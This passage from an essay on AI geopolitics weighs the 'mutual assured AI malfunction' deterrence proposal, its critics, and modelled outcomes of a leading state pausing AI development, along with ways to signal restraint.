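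Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with mutual assured destruction, which relied on a shared vulnerability that the superpowers protected with the ABM Treaty. They therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want states to build the centres far from cities, make clear which actions would bring which response, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. States could still compete in chips and in the use of AI, but none could leap ahead.

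Nuclear deterrence, however, threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In Delaney's summary of the argument for MAIM, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, fear of a rival's superintelligence leads to forcible prevention. The United States feared a Chinese bomb but did not use force to prevent it.

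Another weak point, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is the assumption that rivals can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence, thinks fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let states act on earlier warning signs. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on openness that rivals are reluctant to grant.

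Critics also doubt that states could agree on a red line. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and add that a threat can work without a precise one. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. But shutting down a grid is a single act, and a gradual change gives a rival no obvious moment to strike. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, rose gradually to about a quarter by August 2026.

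In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a state that stops loses its project just as a sabotaged state does. Suppose success is worth 100 and a failed attempt loses 5. If sabotage does no other harm, the attempt is worthwhile unless rivals have at least about a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. If sanctions or retaliation bring a further loss of 50 after a failure, a 65 per cent chance is enough to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

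Rehman and colleagues also fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race and say that clear warnings and talks would reduce it. A frightened government might indeed attack without any doctrine, but preparing for sabotage creates further chances for error. Hendrycks and colleagues note that unpredictable training runs provide cover for attackers, and for the same reason a government could mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. The vulnerability might also not stay mutual, since a leading state whose AI finds software flaws could repair its own networks and attack its rival's.

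Mazarr's critique, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Another critique, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also favours resilience, as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A state that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or to strike first, and it can build that resilience without an agreement. But if it does so by protecting its data centres, it undermines MAIM, which depends on leaving them exposed.

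### Spending a lead on caution

A state that is ahead can also slow down alone, as Amodei proposed democracies do while keeping China behind. In Gan's model, such a state has more time than its lead suggests. At first, a follower six months behind gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's advances. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it takes a year, twice the original lead, to catch a leader that has halted.

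The leader loses most of its advantage early in the halt. In a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, only 59 per cent of the capability gap remains after three months and 31 per cent after six. A government concerned about the gap would therefore see the first months of a halt as the most harmful.

In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for a year and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, close to the 27 per cent if both pause for a year. These illustrative figures assume that the first country to complete its AI development also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example through a "defensive intervention". Without that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe, rather than 7 per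 cent. A Chinese realist would see such an intervention as the American dominance that China is trying to avoid.

The way a leader slows down also matters. A rule that capped the monthly risk from its own AI would reduce its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but raise the worldwide chance of one from 80 to 97 per cent. The leader would slow down most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower could then catch up. Using 5 per cent of its compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety throughout would lower the worldwide chance to 41 per cent.

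Advocates of racing also object that safety researchers may need stronger models, both to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this objection before arguing against racing. It is a good argument against stopping very early, but it is weaker once a leader has models capable enough to reveal the dangers, which Amodei thought was true by 2026.

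A rival might not recognise a state's caution. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how states can signal restraint over AI, cites research on how the Chinese military viewed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power. If Washington slowed a government programme while American companies raced ahead, Beijing would probably conclude that the United States had not slowed down.

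Brundage and Werner suggest that the American government send a clearer signal by paying for large-scale repairs to open-source software. The repairs would make Chinese networks safer as well as American ones, and Washington would give up flaws that its own spies could have exploited.
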